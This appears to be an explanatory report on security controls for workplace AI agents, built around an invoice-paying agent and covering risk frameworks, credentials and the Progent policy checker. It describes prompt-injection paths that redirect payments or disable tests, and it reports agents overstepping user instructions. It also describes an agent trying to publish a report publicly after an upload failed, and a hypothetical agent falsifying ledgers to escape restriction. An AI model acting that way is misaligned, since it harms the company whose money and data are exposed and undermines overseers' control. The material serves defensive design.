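# Controls for AI agents at work: guardrails, approval gates, alerts, evaluations and defences against prompt injection

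## What is an AI agent, and what is a control set?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can respond to a request by searching a mailbox, opening a spreadsheet, changing a customer record or sending money, and it chooses the order of these steps itself. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the term has no settled definition. Its working definition is similarly a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

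Companies now give agents access to mail, code, customer records and payments, so an agent can act on a mistake before anyone has checked it. A control set is the collection of limits, checks, approvals, alerts and tests that an organisation applies to one agent workflow to keep such mistakes rare and small.

A company might use an agent to process invoices that suppliers send by email. The agent reads each invoice, finds the corresponding purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and pays if the two match. The work is repetitive, so it suits automation, but the same system then reads email from outsiders and has the power to move money.

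### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a request to run one tool with particular inputs. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. For one invoice, the cycle might run five times: open the email, read the attachment, look up the purchase order, submit the payment, and mark the invoice as paid.

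In this loop, the model only produces text, and other software turns that text into a payment, so software can always block a request before it is carried out. Each tool result is also added to the same prompt as the company's instructions, so a supplier's email can influence what the model does next.

The prompt also has a size limit, called the context window, which a long job can fill. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the full history with a shorter version, which may omit an instruction given at the start.

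Besides the model, the harness and the tools, an agent has memory and credentials. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides memory into the context window, a scratchpad for work in progress, and a long-term store such as a database. False information in the long-term store can outlast its source. For example, a fraudulent bank account number that the agent saves in March could misdirect a payment in June. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the tools into other systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task and one resource, and advises companies to keep credentials out of the context window. It also warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the systems around it. Isolation depends on the environment the harness runs in.

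### Why a valid credential is not permission

The same guide compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to pay or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent interprets the invoice and the related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

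Suppose the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The conventional software has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription will help it process the invoices, and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the transaction limit, the payment may pass every technical check even though nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI frames the question as whether the renewal belongs to the task, and a working payment credential does not show that it does.

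*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep in this way, testing four models in three harnesses on 286 tasks. Each task had a list, written in advance, of actions that were outside the user's instruction but technically possible. Agents took at least one of these actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate among completed runs was 19.1%, so finishing a task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within the user's instruction. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

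These figures don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work, such as processing invoices. The researchers built their tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, and from variations on them, so the benchmark concentrates on situations known to cause trouble. But it counts only the oversteps its designers listed, and would miss others. I conclude that overstepping is common enough, across all the models tested, that a company cannot assume its own agents won't do it.

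### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about a system that reviews a coding agent's actions, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The subscription renewal is an example of overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but takes initiative that the user would not approve. Anthropic has seen this repeatedly in its own offices. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried instead to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewing system blocked it. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like competent problem-solving.

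In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. The invoice agent might submit a batch of payments through a live bank connection that it believes is a test system. Or it might confuse two suppliers with similar names. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar error, in which a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tried to delete whichever job on the cluster had the most similar name.

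A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, such as an invoice with an instruction in small print to send this and all future payments to a new account. It's possible that nobody at the company will ever see that instruction.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which in the standard sense pursues a goal of its own. Such an invoice agent might falsify ledger entries to hide its errors so that staff would not restrict its access. When Anthropic described the four causes, it wrote that it did not currently see this one in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that several of its models had shown misaligned behaviour during cybersecurity tests, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

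Prompt injection is only part of the problem, though it is the only one of the four with an outside attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that, on 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. A filter for hostile text would miss the ordinary cases, which contain none. A check on the action itself, such as a rule about which accounts may receive money, applies whatever the cause.

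### What a control set contains

The parts of a control set differ in what they do and when they do it. The examples below use the invoice agent.

| Part | Function | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail: an automatic limit or check on what the agent may read, produce or do | Prevents | The payment service refuses any transfer above $5,000 |
| Approval gate: a point at which a proposed action waits for a decision by someone or something other than the agent | Prevents | A change to a supplier's bank details waits for a member of the finance team |
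| Alert: a notice, raised by a recorded event, that asks a person or system to respond | Detects | Three payments to a new account within an hour notify the duty manager |
| Response procedure: steps that staff have agreed in advance | Contains | Staff stop the agent, revoke its payment credential and ask the bank to recall the transfer |
| Evaluation: a repeatable test of how the agent and its controls behave | Tests the other parts | The company runs 50 doctored invoices through the system before each release |

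An approval gate can use an automated reviewer instead of a person. The reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions, as in Anthropic's auto mode. Whatever controls a company chooses, some harm will remain possible, and this remaining possible harm is usually called the blast radius.

Controls can also be either enforced or advisory. An enforced limit is a guardrail applied by software outside the model, which the model's output cannot override. For example, if the payment service rejects transfers above $5,000, the model cannot send $6,000 in one transfer. An advisory check can only influence what happens next. A sentence in the prompt telling the agent to stay below $5,000 is advisory, and so is a second model that recommends escalation but cannot stop the payment. OpenAI sees a use for both because fixed rules handle ambiguity badly, but holds that an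 advisory check should never be the only protection against anything that must not happen automatically.

An automated reviewer with the power to block falls somewhere in between. The agent cannot override its decision, but that decision is a model's judgement and may be wrong. A useful assessment of any control therefore covers both whether the agent can get past a refusal and how reliably the control refuses when it should.

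Enforced limits also have gaps, because each covers only the route it is placed on. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) applies to the built-in command-line tool, while tools from outside providers have to enforce their own guardrails. A company's sandbox may therefore cover some of its agent's tools and leave the rest unprotected. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary that software can enforce, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking, and either can fail while the other works.

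### Keeping the agent operable

An agent is operable if staff can watch it, stop it, correct it and safely change it. An episode from February 2026, which 

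## How are the controls for a particular agent chosen?

Two agents built on the same model can need very different controls. One that summarises news articles for a single reader can do little harm, while one that pays suppliers can lose a lot of money in minutes. A company therefore has to work out what its agent can access, and who outside the company can influence it, before choosing limits and approvals.

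### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI uses three measures to compare agent deployments. The reachable surface is everything an agent can touch, including the records it can read, the actions it can take and the places it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible despite the controls. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing the agent can complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

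For the invoice agent, the reachable surface includes the mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier records and the payment service. If the only limit is the $5,000 cap on each transfer, the maximum completed effect is much larger than $5,000, because the agent can make many transfers. Forty transfers of $4,900, for example, would move $196,000. If the company adds a daily cap of $20,000 that only a person can lift, the reachable surface stays the same, but the agent can pay out at most $20,000 before that person decides.

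An approval gate can also prevent less harm than it seems to. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read sensitive records by then, and that information could still leak through another route the agent is allowed to use. The company therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends. An invoice agent with access to the whole finance mailbox, including payroll correspondence, has the same weakness. A separate mailbox for invoices would remove most of it.

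None of these measures has a formula, and two careful people could disagree about an agent's blast radius. The maximum completed effect is the easiest to determine, at least for payments, because it follows from caps and permissions that staff can look up and test.

### Tracing a path from untrusted content to an action

The measures describe how bad an outcome could be. OpenAI advises companies to find out how it could happen by tracing the path from low-trust content to a consequential effect, and then to identify an independent boundary that limits the effect.

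In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and an attacker has left instructions in the code repository for the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Repository rules block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the main code, so nothing harmful reaches the live product, though the attacker may still waste the agent's time.

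A path through the invoice agent might look like this:

1. An attacker emails an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks.
2. The harness adds the invoice text to the prompt, next to the company's instructions.
3. The model treats the line as genuine and requests a tool call to change the supplier's bank details.
4. The supplier database accepts the change, because the agent's credential allows it to edit records.
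5. The agent matches the invoice to a real purchase order and submits the payment. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is below the limit, so the payment service sends the money.

The company cannot stop outsiders from sending email, and it cannot predict whether the model will act on the line. The database is the first place where the company can reliably break the path, by refusing the agent's edits or holding them for a person to review. The payment service could also refuse to pay any account that the finance team has not verified. The $5,000 limit is enforced too, but here it only reduces the loss. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means at the database and the payment service.

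Staff need to trace each consequential action separately. An agent that can both read confidential prices and email outsiders could disclose those prices, even if each permission looks harmless alone. For a large system, OpenAI suggests first modelling the parts separately, starting with credentials, the environment the agent runs in, the points that check access requests, and the tools. Staff also have to repeat the work when a tool changes, since an update can let a previously read-only connector write data.

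Tracing finds only the paths that somebody thinks of. A published list of known risks makes it harder to overlook one.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability framework

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, publishes a framework that contains a list of controls and a procedure for using it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the framework. Singapore's national guidance on agents refers organisations to GovTech's framework for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

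The procedure starts with a list of the agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can take by itself. Khoo and colleagues prefer this to a list of tools because many tools do the same thing and a single tool can do many things, so rules written for each tool would soon be out of date. The framework has 13 capabilities, which range from planning and internet search to running code. The invoice agent has at least planning, tool use, business transactions, and file and data management. If it also writes to suppliers without human review, it has the official communication capability, which carries the risk that it will make false promises in the company's name.

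The company then draws the relevant risks from a register. Each entry combines a source within the system, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The failure may come from the agent, an outsider who manipulates it, or a faulty tool. The December 2025 version, which LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* reproduces, contains 46 risks. Eighteen concern the parts and design that agents have in common, such as memory and access roles, and GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* treats these as a baseline for every agent. The other 28 depend on the agent's capabilities. For example, the ability to carry out business transactions adds two risks, unauthorised payments and leaked payment credentials.

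Next, staff score each risk's impact and likelihood on separate scales of 1 to 5. Impact depends on the setting, so an invented fact may be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. Likelihood depends on how easily the failure can recur and how much access an attacker would need. Khoo and colleagues give prompt injection through malicious websites an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 5 for a research agent, because attackers have already used this attack and need no access to the company's systems.

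The company sets a minimum for each score, and a risk stays on the list only if it meets both. Every remaining risk has linked controls at three levels:

- Level 0 controls are fundamental, and the company must adopt them as written.
- Level 1 controls are standard, and the company should adopt them or adapt them in a meaningful way.
- Level 2 controls are best practice, which Khoo and colleagues recommend for high-risk systems.

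For payments, the Level 1 controls include requiring a user to explicitly confirm each transaction before it happens, and letting the agent only propose payments while a separate system executes them. Fraud detection on the proposed payments is a Level 2 control.

Finally, the company assesses the remaining risk. Khoo and colleagues name two common sources: a detector trained on old attacks may miss new ones, and two capabilities may be dangerous only in combination. If the risk is too high, the company needs further measures, which may include non-technical ones.

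Khoo and colleagues work through two examples of hypothetical agents. One researches a topic on the web and writes a report. The other lets people without technical training build simple web applications and puts them on a staging server (a test copy of the live environment).

| | Research agent | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact score | 3 | 3 |
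| Minimum likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |
| Linked controls | 17 | More than 17; no figure given |

The coding agent has 25 relevant risks and the other agent has 10, partly because the coding agent can do more and partly because its hypothetical company was more cautious and chose a lower likelihood threshold.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

The scores are judgements, and a small change in a score or threshold can remove important controls. Khoo and colleagues give the coding agent's risk of deleting database tables or files an impact of 3, because the application never leaves the staging server, and a likelihood of 4 out of 5. With an impact threshold of 3, the risk stays on the list. If the company raised the threshold to 4, the risk would be removed, and the framework would not require the company to adopt the controls linked to it. The likelihood score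 is also debatable. Khoo and colleagues chose it because other coding agents had failed in this way, but they also describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

Requiring both minimums creates a different problem because it excludes rare catastrophes. Suppose a company gives the theft of its entire operating balance an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. The coding agent's thresholds of 3 on each scale would exclude this risk but keep one scored 3 on both. If the company multiplied the scores instead, the theft would score 10 and the other risk 9. A simple fix is to keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems. The maximum completed effect is useful here because it does not depend on a guess about likelihood.

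Scoring risks with existing safeguards in place can also hide the need for those safeguards. In the research agent's assessment, the use of an untrustworthy model has an impact of 3, which meets the threshold, but a likelihood of only 1, because the agent already uses models from trusted providers. The framework would otherwise prescribe this same safeguard, but the low score removes the risk from the list. A team that later switched to a cheaper model might not know that the assessment relied on the old one. Companies can avoid this by scoring each risk twice, once without controls and once with them.

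The published examples also contain some inconsistencies. The coding agent supposedly faces 48 risks, but the register has only 46. The ten relevant risks for the research agent include numbers 53 and 54, which are not in the register. The detailed scoring of the same agent has 28 entries, not 38, and marks nine as relevant, not ten. The totals probably come from an earlier edition of the register. The examples show how the procedure narrows a list, but their totals are a poor guide to how many controls an agent should have. The levels are also inconsistent, since human approval before high-impact actions is at Level 1, while a nearly identical control for high-impact or irreversible tool actions is at Level 0.

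Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) came closest to testing it in *ARCvisor*. They built a tool that uses language models to identify an agent's capabilities and propose the scores, which people then edit. In a small survey inside their own organisation, participants rated the tool's accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all of them said it cut assessment time by more than half. These opinions don't show that the resulting controls prevented any harm. One participant reported that the tool had missed one of his system's capabilities, which is a more serious mistake than a wrong score because every risk tied to that capability goes unexamined.

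The framework is still a useful checklist. A company can use its numbers to record why it made a choice and to apply the same procedure to many agents, but they cannot show that an agent is safe.

### Other starting points

OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists, released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The list took more than a year to produce and had over 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect it to the rapid shift from chatbots to agents that plan and act. The names of the ten entries below follow FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), and the examples apply the entries to the invoice agent.

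| OWASP entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | Text in an invoice makes the agent pay an attacker |
| Tool misuse | The agent pays the same invoice repeatedly |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An employee gets the agent to approve a payment that the employee could not approve |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the agent's document reader sends copies of invoices to an outsider |
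| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script hidden in an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account number stays in the agent's memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker alters a purchasing agent's message about a delivery |
| Cascading failures | One wrong price spreads to the agents that handle orders, invoices and budgets |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent's confident explanation persuades a manager to approve a false invoice |
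| Rogue agents | The agent makes payments outside its task while appearing to work normally |

The list also comes with a general principle, least agency. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises it as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting access, because two agents with the same payment credential have different amounts of autonomy if one pays immediately and the other waits for a person's approval.

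The list has only ten entries, so a team can discuss it in one meeting. But it is general, and a company still has to decide which entries matter most for its own agent. It can do that by tracing paths or scoring risks.

Government agencies have produced a broader guide. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, is the joint work of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It divides the risks into five categories:

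- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks arise from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread.
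- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The scenario for privilege risks is close to the running example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the workflow inherits the agent's privileges and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. The scenario raises the question of what an attacker could do by taking over one of the agent's tools, which a trace starting from hostile invoices could miss.

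The guide also usefully covers accountability, which none of OWASP's ten headings mentions. For human oversight, the agencies recommend classifying actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood. GovTech's two scores don't measure reversibility separately, so a $4,000 payment that the bank can recall may get the same impact score as one that it can't, though the irreversible payment deserves a stricter control.

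The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent. A company might abolish a low-value process or automate it with something less risky. If nearly all of a company's invoices arrive in one standard format, conventional software with fixed matching rules may be enough.

Organisations that follow US federal standards might look to NIST, the US standards institute, but its material for agents is unfinished. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and setting values, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, but both were still only proposed use cases in October 2026, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The only outline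 NIST had released by then, published in January 2026, covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications.

In October 2026, NIST also renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's subject is unchanged. Until NIST publishes the agent overlays, organisations that use SP 800-53 have to work out for themselves how to adapt the catalogue to agents.

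### How much should a company delegate?

All these methods help a company choose controls for an agent it has decided to use. They don't settle how much the agent should do, and published advice on that conflicts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. OpenAI would let a company start with a narrow purpose and expand the agent's capabilities as it gathers evidence that the agent's limits work.

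The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. Test results may change with small differences in wording and vary between scenarios, and tests may capture only part of real working conditions. Agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The agencies conclude that these gaps make it nearly impossible to validate agent security reliably. They add that standards are immature and that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents. Until this improves, they would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

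OpenAI argues that if controls make legitimate work difficult, staff may avoid the approved agent or turn to one that the company does not supervise, which could leave the company with less protection than before. It also says that before each expansion of access, the company should document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval, and confirm that monitoring and recovery still work. OpenAI sells agents and benefits when companies use them more widely, but unsupervised tools are still a real problem.

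The two positions are closer than the main advice suggests. The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding their access and autonomy gradually and reducing both after failures. They also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted them. The two positions differ mainly on whether today's evidence can justify moving an agent beyond low-risk work.

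That depends on what the evidence is about. The agencies are right that a good record is weak support for giving an agent more freedom. Suppose the invoice agent handles 500 invoices without a wrong payment. Even if future invoices resemble those 500, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or six wrong payments in every thousand. And if no attacker targeted the agent during the trial, its record is almost no evidence of how it would respond to an attack.

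Evidence about an enforced limit can be much stronger. Staff can submit payments above the cap, or to unverified accounts, and see whether the payment service refuses them. The result does not depend on the model's judgement, although the tests still have to cover every way of making a payment. OpenAI's condition for expansion also concerns whether the limits work, rather than whether the agent has behaved well so far.

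A company can reasonably widen an agent's autonomy as long as it could accept the largest loss the agent's completed actions could cause. The invoice agent might start by matching invoices and preparing payments for a person to release. Later, it could pay small amounts to verified accounts by itself, under a daily cap. Neither side defines "low-risk" in money, so each company has to set that figure itself, preferably before the agent's good record makes a higher one tempting.

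## What should guardrails limit or block?

Enforced limits should come first, because they still work when the model is mistaken or an attacker has manipulated it. They determine which systems the agent can access, which tools it can use, where it can send data and how much it can spend. Filters that estimate whether text is harmful or off-task should come second, because some of their estimates will be wrong.

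### Identity and credentials

An agent needs its own account in the company's systems. If an invoice agent logs in with the finance manager's account, it gets all the manager's permissions, and the payment log can't show whether the agent or the manager sent the money. With a separate account, staff can give the agent fewer permissions and can suspend it without locking the manager out.

OpenAI describes a way to tie access to a task as well. When someone gives the agent a job, the company's software creates a task token, a digital pass that records the job, the person who requested it and the agent that will do it. The harness exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works for one resource and one action, and soon expires. The invoice agent might get a credential that lets it read a single purchase order for ten minutes, so an attacker who stole the credential could not use it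 to pay anyone.

Short credential lifetimes also help in an emergency. Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel a token that another service already holds, and old credentials can keep working after a company stops issuing new ones. If nobody revokes a stolen credential, it still stops working when it expires.

### Tools and their inputs

Companies routinely grant more access than anyone uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Agents do this more often after a temporary failure, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). If a supplier lookup times out,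 for example, the invoice agent might switch to a database administration tool that can also delete the supplier's record.

Developers can instruct or train agents to prefer less powerful tools and to retry before escalating. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) explores both approaches, but they are advisory because they only influence the model. An approved tool list can be an enforced limit if a gateway between the agent and its tools rejects calls to any tool not on the list. OpenAI recommends approving particular actions rather than whole services, because searching a ticket system is much less risky than administering it.

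Tool access also has finer settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels, which the invoice agent could apply as follows:

| Level | Limit for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- |
| Which tools the agent can see | No database administration tool |
| Whether the current step needs the tool | No payment until an invoice matches a purchase order |
| Which inputs the tool accepts | Only verified accounts, and at most $5,000 |
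| How much data the tool returns | Supplier records arrive without tax numbers |
| What a second agent inherits | A document-reading agent gets no access to payments |

A cap on each transfer is a simple input check, but a daily cap also needs a running total. The payment service should keep that total, because an agent could lose it when the harness compacts the conversation, and an attacker could trick the agent into treating the total as zero.

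### Isolation, network destinations and ceilings

Isolated execution means running the agent's commands in a sandbox that contains only the files the task needs. If a malicious attachment takes control of the invoice agent's document reader, the attacker can reach only that invoice instead of the whole finance server. This works only if the sandbox holds no powerful credentials and has limited network access.

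Software outside the sandbox limits the agent's network access by checking each outgoing connection against a list of permitted destinations. This matters even for an agent that only reads web pages, because a web address can carry data. An attacker could get the agent to open a link to the attacker's site with a supplier's prices added to the end of the address. The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser limit, used by some developers, that stops agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. The invoice agent can work under the stricter list because it needs only the mail server, the purchase orders, the supplier records and the payment service.

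An agent may keep running because its model never returns a final message, so guardrails should limit how long it can continue. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) had to drop a whole group of travel tasks from an experiment in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* because their small model went into extremely long loops. The harness can count tool calls, minutes and spending on the model, and stop the run when any of them reaches its ceiling. If an invoice normally takes five steps, a ceiling of 20 allows for some retries. If the agent starts other agents, their use should count towards the same ceilings. Otherwise, it could get around them by delegating.

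### Why tools need a joint review

The invoice agent routinely reads supplier records and sends email, but together these abilities let it disclose one supplier's prices to another. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more general danger that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is anything that people without authority over the task could have written or changed. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in that content to make the agent collect private data and send it to the attacker.

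One proposal is never to let an agent read untrusted content, access private data and send messages to outsiders all at once. An agent that processes invoices has to read outsiders' invoices and the company's purchase orders, so its outgoing messages are the easiest part to restrict. The mail tool could send only to the address in the supplier's verified record. That would stop an attacker from adding a new recipient, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over a real supplier's mailbox. A fixed template with fields for the invoice number and payment date would greatly reduce how much stolen data a message could carry.

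Other combinations can undo a limit completely. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls, since the agent could write a program to send what the mail tool blocked.

The combination of permissions may also span several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining permissions across a company's agents before deployment. Suppose one agent reads payroll files and writes summaries to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and emails suppliers. Together they could send payroll data to suppliers, but reviewing each agent separately would miss this risk because neither could do it alone.

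### Why an update needs a new review

An update can change what a tool does or how it is described, and either change can be dangerous. The harness puts the description in the prompt to tell the model how to use the tool, so the tool's provider could change the agent's behaviour by editing one sentence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares adding these descriptions to the prompt with loading new code into software while it is running.

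A company can record a digital fingerprint of each approved tool's description, inputs and code. Web browsers can do a similar check to confirm that a script from another company is the one the site's developer approved. If a tool's fingerprint changes, the gateway blocks the tool until its owner has reviewed the new version. The company can't fingerprint code that runs on a provider's servers, so some changes will still go unnoticed, which is another reason to enforce limits on payments and network destinations from outside the tool.

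### How Progent checks a tool call

Whether an action is safe often depends on the task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, which may be right when the goal is to clear out junk and wrong otherwise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system that creates a policy for each task and checks every tool call against it. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its inputs meet certain conditions.

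A payment policy in this style might look like this:

```
FORBID send_payment IF amount > 5000
       THEN ask the finance team
ALLOW  send_payment IF account is in verified_accounts
ALLOW  read_invoice
ALLOW  find_purchase_order
OTHERWISE block the call and return an error message
```

Suppose a stationery supplier sends an invoice for $1,840 that matches a purchase order. The agent requests `send_payment` with that amount and the supplier's verified account. Progent checks the forbid rule first, which doesn't apply because the amount is below $5,000. The allow rule applies because the account is on the list, so the payment goes through.

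The next invoice is also for $1,840, but one line gives a new bank account. The model acts on that line and requests a payment to the new account. Neither the forbid rule nor the allow rule applies, so Progent blocks the call by default. It returns an error message with the reason and an instruction to continue the task with other tools or inputs. If the agent then tries to add the new account to the supplier's record, Progent blocks that too, since no rule allows it.

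These rules check one call at a time, so the payment service still needs its daily cap. The rules also can't detect a false invoice that sends money to a real supplier's account. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and those that affect only what the agent writes.

In Progent, people can write permanent rules, and a language model writes the rest from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. An attacker's text might influence that model, so Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old one blocked. For example, restricting payments to the one account on the current purchase order would take effect immediately, but adding an account would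 need approval. Only 6% of updates needed approval in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

### How well does Progent work?

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent greatly reduced the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the rate was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both. The system approved every proposed policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the results depend heavily on how well the model wrote the policies and provide little evidence of how much protection approval adds. When a person with strong security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

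Other researchers have since tested Progent under harder conditions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 open-ended tasks that average 7.1 steps and 33 tools, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction that it finds along the way. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with other models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) returned to AgentDojo with an adaptive attack, revised in response to the defence it faced.

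| Test | Agent's model | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | 45.2%, 27.1% (under attack) |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo, adaptive attack | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, 7.7% | Loss of at most 7 points |
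| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 6.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 50.4%, 11.8% | 45.0%, 5.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentDyn | Qwen3.5-35B | 32.1%, 91.1% | 68.3%, 6.7% |

Progent blocked most attacks in every test but one. Narisetty and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the model that writes the policies, and only 2.6% of attempts succeeded. They caution that disguising the attack as harmless may have made the agent less likely to follow it, so the success rate may be low because the attack was weak.

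The exception is hard to explain, because a check that only blocks calls should not make attacks more successful. The policies or the scoring may be at fault. Shi and colleagues found one scoring problem in the AgentDojo benchmark, which counted an attack as successful even though Progent had blocked the call. Something similar may have happened here, but the result is still a reason for a company to test the system with its own model before relying on it.

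The loss of useful work on AgentDyn is more consistent. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything the agent needed. Narisetty and colleagues also counted about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent.

Most of these problems come from having a model write the rules during the task. An invoice workflow has few tools and a predictable order, so staff can write its rules in advance, as in the policy above. These rules need no extra model calls, but they can still be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Staff can test for errors by submitting payments that the rules should refuse. Nobody can list in advance all the actions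 an open-ended assistant will need, and the evidence for Progent is much weaker for such assistants.

### Filters that estimate

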